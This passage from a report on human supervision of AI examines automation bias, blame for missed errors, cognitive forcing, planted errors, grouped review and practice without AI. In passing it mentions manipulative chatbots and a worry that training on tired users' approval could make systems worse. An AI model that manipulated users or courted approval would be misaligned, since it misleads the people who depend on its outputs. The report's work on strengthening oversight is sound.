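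Clients usually can't check a lawyer's work, so they need someone who will lose something if it is wrong. The engineer who bore only a quarter of the cost of her errors had a good reason to stop checking, but a fine or a threat to her licence would give her a reason to continue. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors than others did.

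The students had other instruments to check, however, and accountability can't help someone who has no useful way to check. Suppose the AI makes errors in 5% of cases, checking a case takes 15 minutes and fixing an error takes 30. By the earlier formula, if a check finds 80% of the errors, checking is worthwhile for the supervisor once the penalty for a missed error is equivalent to about 405 minutes of her time. If a check finds only 2%, the penalty would have to be equivalent to about 250 hours, and if it finds none, no penalty would make checking worthwhile.

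A severe penalty can then lead the supervisor to refuse the work, which could be the right outcome. It can also lead her to reject good outputs to protect herself, or to hide mistakes that the organisation needs to hear about. The growing number of invented-citation cases suggests that penalties alone won't end the problem, even where checking is easy. It doesn't show that penalties have failed, because far more lawyers now use AI and courts know what to look for.

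Protecting clients requires only that somebody compensate them. A firm can do that whether or not an employee was careless, and it can usually insure against the loss more easily than the employee can. Making the firm pay also gives it a reason to allow enough time for review.

### When blame is fair

Before an organisation blames a supervisor for missing an error, it should ask whether she had enough time, the relevant information, the authority to act and the skill to recognise the problem. The supervisors in the cases above differed in which of these they had.

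| | Lawyer with invented cases | Insurance doctor | Doctor using Epic's sepsis model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough for three AI reviews | About a second | Enough to assess one patient |
| Information | Legal databases | In a file the process let her skip | Single alerts, not the overall error rate |
| Authority | Could withhold the brief | Could refuse to sign, perhaps at a cost | Could ignore an alert, but not replace the model |
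| Skill | Trained to read cases | Trained to assess treatment | Trained in medicine, not in validating models |
| Fair blame | For the false citations | For signing, if she could refuse | For ignoring clear signs in a patient, not for the model's general failure |

A supervisor may lack one of these conditions because of her own choices. An engineer who starts five agents to impress her manager, and then can't keep up, is more responsible for what she misses than one whose manager required all five. Likewise, someone who turned down training is more responsible for errors she lacks the skill to catch than someone whose employer never offered it.

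An organisation can also test whether an error was reasonably catchable by planting similar errors in work that other competent supervisors review, under the same time limits, and counting how many they find. Suppose careful reviewers catch 90% of one kind of error and careless reviewers catch 30%. A careless reviewer is then seven times as likely to miss one, so a miss is a reason to look at how the reviewer works. If careful reviewers catch only 10% and careless ones 5%, both miss nearly all of them, and a miss is almost no evidence of whether the reviewer was careful.

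When even a careful supervisor would have missed the error, the deployer should explain why it relied on supervision, and the provider should explain what it knew about the system's failures. Sometimes neither could have foreseen the problem, and then nobody deserves punishment. But the patient or client has still suffered a loss, and it seems fairer for the organisations that profit from the delegation to pay for that loss than for the patient or client to bear it.

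## How can attention and skill be preserved?

Preserving every skill that an AI system takes over would use up much of the time that delegation saves, so an organisation has to choose which skills to keep. It helps to ask when anyone would need each one.

Supervisors use some skills every day to judge what the system produces. A lawyer reviewing an AI draft needs to know what the deal requires to notice that a clause is missing. Other skills matter only when the system fails. A pilot needs to be able to fly at high altitude without reliable speed readings, even if she never has to do it outside a simulator. Some skills can lapse safely. A programmer who forgets the exact commands for drawing a chart can look them up, and she will see at once if the chart comes out wrong.

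Emergency skills are worth paying for mainly in work that can't wait for the system to come back, such as treating sepsis.

Organisations can easily abandon a skill too soon, because people often learn one thing by practising another. Engineers who search code for a fault, for instance, also learn what they need to know about the program to judge an agent's repairs. An organisation can test whether a skill is needed for checking by giving work with known errors to people who still have the skill and to people who have lost it. If both groups catch the same share of the errors, and nobody would need the skill in an outage, the organisation can probably stop maintaining it.

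Wood and Rebera would prioritise practical judgement, by which they mean seeing what matters in a situation that no rule settles. They also suggest treating it as a finite resource. They offer no data for this, but it supports the sensible advice that an organisation shouldn't use up its experts' judgement on routine approvals.

### An inventory of proposals

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to protect supervisors' attention and skill, in six groups.

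| Group | Example | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The user records a decision before seeing the agent's | Independent thought |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all of it for review | Fewer decisions, each with more context |
| Behavioural monitoring | Software tracks whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | Early warning of fatigue |
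| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the task without AI | Lasting expertise |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Rested reviewers |
| Role design | The reviewer gains nothing from an approval | Freedom to object |

One position paper recommends combining several measures, partly because breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits don't depend on a tired reviewer's own judgement. That is a good reason, but the paper tests none of the measures, and the evidence for them ranges from randomised experiments to none.

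### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI system's answer first tend to stay close to it. Writing down their own view before they see it should make them more independent, and lets the organisation compare the two answers later.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of showing AI findings to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings immediately, while others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds when the AI's findings differed from theirs. They took no longer, but they found the AI less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, which is worrying because the measure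 is meant to encourage scrutiny.

The AI was more accurate than these radiologists, so resisting it wasn't clearly an advantage. Everett and colleagues found a similar drawback in their trial with physicians. Those who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%), though overall scores didn't differ significantly. Consulting the AI afterwards still helped the physicians who answered first, whose scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

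Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI's analysis may not have been independent of the physicians' answers. Physicians pasted in their own answers along with the case, and although the AI had instructions to analyse the case first, the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore run the AI on the case before giving it the doctor's answer.

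Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's makes most sense where people and the AI make different mistakes. In the small British mammography experiment, for example, readers found far more of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked without it. Committing first is less useful where the AI is much better than the person, but it still lets the reviewer practise the whole task and immediately compare her answer with the AI's, while the patient still gets the AI's help.

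Before opening an agent's repair, an engineer could write down what she thinks the cause is, which files the change should touch and one test it must pass, even though she can't write her own version of every repair. This is only a suggestion, but it would address the main difficulty in the programming experiment, in which most people who missed a defect had never thought of a relevant test.

### Cognitive forcing

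Committing first is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts people so that they think before accepting an answer. In the best-known experiment on these, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it, identifying the right ingredient three times in four. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it or give their own answer first.

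When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 48% of the time under the forcing designs (an effect size of 0.36 standard deviations). Forcing also raised correct answers in these cases from 8% to 27%. People without AI got 49% right, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

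Across all the meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was right on about three quarters of the meals, these averages imply that forcing made people roughly five points less accurate when the AI was right. That is acceptable if following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, but not if the two are equally harmful.

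Later results are weaker. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk. *Who Does What?*, which covers the roles people assign to language models, cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse. Results in medicine were already mixed before AI. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes in one randomised trial, but in another study, training medical students in forcing strategies made no difference.

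*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test for AI agents. In the study, 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for a writing task. One prompt asked people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, and another asked how the result would differ if a key step changed. Some participants got both prompts and some got neither.

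Ghosh and colleagues write in their abstract that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance". After they corrected for the number of comparisons, however, it did better than the what-if prompt but not better than having no prompt. In an adjusted analysis, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt. That is hard to reconcile with the raw results, in which the group given the assumptions prompt was the most accurate, so this experiment is not yet a sound basis for a company's review process.

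### Easier checks and plainer advice

Helping people check AI answers may reduce overreliance more than making them think harder. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, on finding the shortest route through a network and correcting short texts. AI suggestions came with a full explanation, a partial one meant to make people work out the rest, or none. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full ones reduced it more, perhaps because people can verify a route more easily when they see all the reasoning behind it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem.

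Designers can also change how the AI gives its advice. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. However, a flag that is easy to disregard may also have little effect when it is correct.

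Warnings are even cheaper. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) concludes from three experiments in a medical setting that a warning makes people less likely to adopt an AI system's biases. Hospitals should try warnings because they cost almost nothing, but shouldn't rely on them, since even physicians trained in AI were susceptible to planted errors.

### Planted errors

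Airport security agencies use software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. The screener finds out immediately whether she caught it. The agency learns what share of these images its screeners catch. Screeners also see weapons more often, which should counteract the low-prevalence effect.

Laboratory evidence supports the second benefit. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. Short retraining periods with many targets and full feedback did help, and people kept the benefit when targets became rare again. The improvement that Dissanayake and colleagues saw after participants learned their earlier results is also consistent with this benefit, although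 practice or suspicion could explain part of it.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the work of AI agents and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. No experiment has yet shown how well this works with agents in an ordinary workplace.

A company would also need many planted errors to judge one reviewer. If she catches 14 out of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. Checking those 20 cases takes five hours at 15 minutes each, so it is more practical to measure a whole team and use individual misses as feedback.

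Planting errors has other drawbacks. If a reviewer approves a planted error, the company has to remove it before it reaches a customer, which is easy for a picture of a gun but harder for a line of code that other changes soon build on. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors. And a company can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, so a good score doesn't show that its reviewers would catch a new kind.

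### Grouped review and limits on workload

An agent that asks for permission at every step makes its user take many small decisions with little context. Under grouped review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows the user all the changes together. If one action in 100 is harmful and errors are independent, about 40% of groups of 50 actions contain at least one harmful action. The user therefore has much more reason to check a group than a single action, although she still has to find any harmful action within it.

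Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouped review, but there is little direct evidence that it catches more errors. Groups can also get too big. SmartBear, a company that sells review software, studied about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco for *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) and reported that reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger changes. It advised against reviewing more than about 400 lines at a time. Larger changes may contain more routine code, so the finding doesn't prove that reviewers were skimming, but the 400-line limit is a reasonable starting point.

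Grouping actions for later review is safe only if the user can undo them. Reviewing a list of 50 changes doesn't help if one of them has already erased a database, so irreversible actions still need approval beforehand.

Some regulators limit how much one person may check. US rules allow a laboratory technologist to examine no more than 100 cervical smear slides by eye in 24 hours, and require the laboratory to re-examine at least 10% of the cases its technologists pass as normal. European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous viewing, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. The research on vigilance makes such limits plausible, but the right limits for reviewing contracts or code could be quite different.

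If reviewers alternate 20 minutes of reviewing with ten minutes off, the organisation needs 50% more reviewers, unless they can do other useful work in between. A limit on reviewing also creates a backlog when agents produce more than reviewers are allowed to check. The organisation then has to slow the agents down, hire more reviewers, or openly decide to check only a sample. This is an advantage of the limit, because without one, reviewers reduce the checking themselves by reading less carefully, without telling anyone.

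### Practising without the AI

Mitchell and colleagues propose that professionals preserve their skills by regularly doing their tasks without AI. In Marchi and Corbetta's survey of lung specialists, 84% supported training sessions without AI, and 70% supported rules that would include a minimum number of unaided procedures. These are opinions, though, and no one has established how much practice is enough.

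How much patients lose when doctors practise without AI depends on how much the AI helps. Pedersen and colleagues report that in the Norwegian trial, less experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations with AI, compared with 31.9% before they had it. By these raw figures, if such a doctor did 100 examinations without AI for practice, she would find polyps of this size in about eight fewer patients. The experienced doctors did no better with AI, so their patients would apparently lose little. Unaided practice is therefore worst for the patients of less experienced doctors, although those doctors need the practice most.

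The earlier invented example shows how much practice might be worthwhile. With the better AI system, 0.7% of delegated cases ended in a harmful error, while staff who were out of practice got 15% wrong by hand. If practice brought their error rate back down to 5%, each practice case would still be 4.3 percentage points riskier than a delegated one, but staff would make fewer errors when the AI was unavailable.

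| | AI unavailable in 2% of cases | AI unavailable in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Practice restores only unaided skill | 5% | 12% |
| Practice also raises the share of AI errors caught from 30% to 80% | 15% | 21% |

The table gives the largest share of ordinary cases that staff could do by hand without increasing total harmful errors. The figures leave out the extra errors staff would make while getting back into practice, and are calculated as if nobody checks their practice work. If staff need to do one case in 50 by hand to maintain the skill, the practice is justified in all four situations. If they need to do one in ten, practice does more harm than good where the system rarely fails, unless it also makes people better supervisors.

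Organisations can have professionals practise without AI while patients and clients still benefit from it. A trainee endoscopist could work without seeing the AI's markings while a senior doctor watches them on another screen and points out anything the trainee misses. A lawyer could draft a contract without AI and then have the AI look for gaps.

Workers may not practise in their own time. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that coding skills were "getting rusty", and another feared falling behind co-workers who used AI. An employer that wants people to practise without AI has to allow for slower work on the days they do, or they will look unproductive.

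### Simulators and rotation

Simulators let people practise without endangering anyone, including on failures they may never meet at work. The evidence that simulation teaches skills is good. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (2011), by David Cook and colleagues, combined 609 studies, mostly comparing simulation with no training. Simulation improved trainees' knowledge by about 1.2 standard deviations and had a smaller but still substantial effect on patients, of about 0.5. Most of this research is about people learning a skill, so it doesn't show how often experts need to return to the simulator to keep one.

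Lawyers and programmers could practice on old cases, much as pilots practice in flight simulators. A company could restore a program to the day before somebody fixed a difficult fault and ask an engineer to find it without an AI agent. A law firm could give an associate the original documents from a deal whose contract later led to a dispute. Both exercises have known answers, so people get feedback, and they require only staff time. Nobody seems to have tested whether such exercises preserve the skills of people who work with AI.

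Rotation can mean moving people to a different task before they tire, or moving them between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The only evidence close to the second kind comes from the Japanese and Polish colonoscopy studies. Their results conflict, and neither study tested rotation as a remedy.

Rotating people too often also causes problems, because a reviewer who moves to a new codebase every month never gets to know one well enough to judge changes to it. It's probably better to rotate her between writing and reviewing code in the same program.

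### What aviation and endoscopy have done

In a 2013 safety alert called *Manual Flight Operations*, the US aviation regulator warned that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, such as when workload is low. The alert is advisory and sets no minimum number of hours for manual flying, although Marchi and Corbetta describe the regulator as requiring one.

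Hand-flying on a quiet day limits the danger, but pilots don't get to practise in the conditions where they most need the skill. US rules therefore require airline pilots to practise certain emergencies in a simulator, including flying manually after losing reliable airspeed readings, the situation in which the Air France crew got into trouble. It makes sense to practise routine flying at work and rare failures in the simulator. There is no good estimate of how many accidents this approach has prevented, because such accidents were already very rare.

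The guidance also focuses on handling the aircraft, but the pilots in Casner's experiment had more trouble working out where they were and what to do next. Professionals who copy aviation should practise the thinking that AI has taken over. A lawyer who takes a contract's list of clauses from an AI system doesn't practise choosing them, even if she types the contract herself.

Pedersen and colleagues report that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recently published a curriculum for using AI safely and effectively, in response to unanswered questions about how doctors and AI work together. A curriculum can make training more consistent, but that doesn't show that doctors who follow it keep their skills. To find out, hospitals would have to compare the unaided detection rates of doctors who had and hadn't followed it, ideally after several years of using AI.

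Teaching the concepts is the easier part of training. Only 38% of the specialists surveyed by Marchi and Corbetta already knew the term "automation bias", but 81% considered it relevant after reading a definition. A course should also have doctors look for real errors, and it should measure how many they catch.

### Friction and surveillance

Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked designs less when the designs were better at making them careful, though the evidence for this trade-off is a little weaker than it sounds. Participants found these designs more complex, but they rated their wish to use them at 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for the simpler designs, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearer finding was that people who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

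User ratings are therefore a poor way to choose a safeguard. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, participants considered the what-if prompt more helpful, but those who received it relied more on faulty output than those who received the assumptions prompt. Dislike still matters, because workers will look for a way round a safeguard that annoys them. A company can limit this by adding friction only to actions that are costly or hard to undo.

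Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured how often participants chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement when the AI was wrong, and found that forcing mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. But people who enjoy it less also got much better at the simpler task of spotting the right ingredient, so the difference in benefit may be smaller than it first appears.

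Monitoring reviewers raises a more serious problem. Software can record how long they spend on each case, how often they disagree with the AI and how many planted errors they miss. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data to assess performance, and that people change their behaviour once a number becomes a target. For example, a reviewer could leave a document open without reading it to increase her recorded reading time, or reject good work to increase how often she disagrees with the AI.

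Catching planted errors is harder to fake than reading time, but being tested this way can still make people anxious or overcautious. In a fair system, managers would tell reviewers in advance that some errors are planted, count false alarms as well as misses, and keep individual results out of pay decisions. They should also look at workload before blaming anyone, because a team whose results get much worse every afternoon probably has too much to read.

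### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to efforts to preserve attention and skill. One is that the effects of agents on both are modest and will fade as people get used to them, as happened with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also cite workers' reports of declining attention and the brain measurements from the essay experiment, and argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt.

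The reports and brain measurements can't show whether people will adapt later, so they add little. The argument about speed is stronger because a reviewer who has learned where one model goes wrong may have to start again with the next. The programming experiment offers more direct support, since seeing their own results seemed to help people catch errors, while frequent use of agents did not. People can adapt to mistakes they find out about, so the reply is convincing for silent errors, unless somebody tells reviewers what they missed, but less convincing for visible ones.

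Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools will be enough. But they reply that users have to understand an explanation to benefit from it, that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can fix an exhausting schedule or put a qualified person in the job. These points are right, and a tool also can't give a reviewer more time or the authority to refuse.

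Dissanayake and colleagues found that people readily noticed faulty code when a check failed visibly, so a test that exposes hidden defects may help more than a course on staying alert. Full explanations also did better than partial ones designed to make people think. Where possible, companies should make checks quick and reliable before they add friction or train people to resist fatigue.

The last objection is that better-aligned AI, which more reliably does what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that regulations still require oversight. They add that some failures are unavoidable because users want conflicting things, and that training on the approval of tired users could make systems worse.

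The legal point is weak because a law can require oversight that doesn't work. The worry about tired users hasn't been tested. The point about conflicting wishes is stronger. Even an aligned agent that sincerely tried to help, if that is the right way to put it, would have to guess what an engineer meant by a vague request and could get a fact wrong.

AI systems could, however, become so reliable that checking every case is pointless, as has already happened in some screening for diabetic eye disease. An organisation that reached this point could let many of its reviewers' habits lapse, but it would still need a few people who can do the task well enough to measure the system's error rate on a sample of cases and notice when that rate changes.
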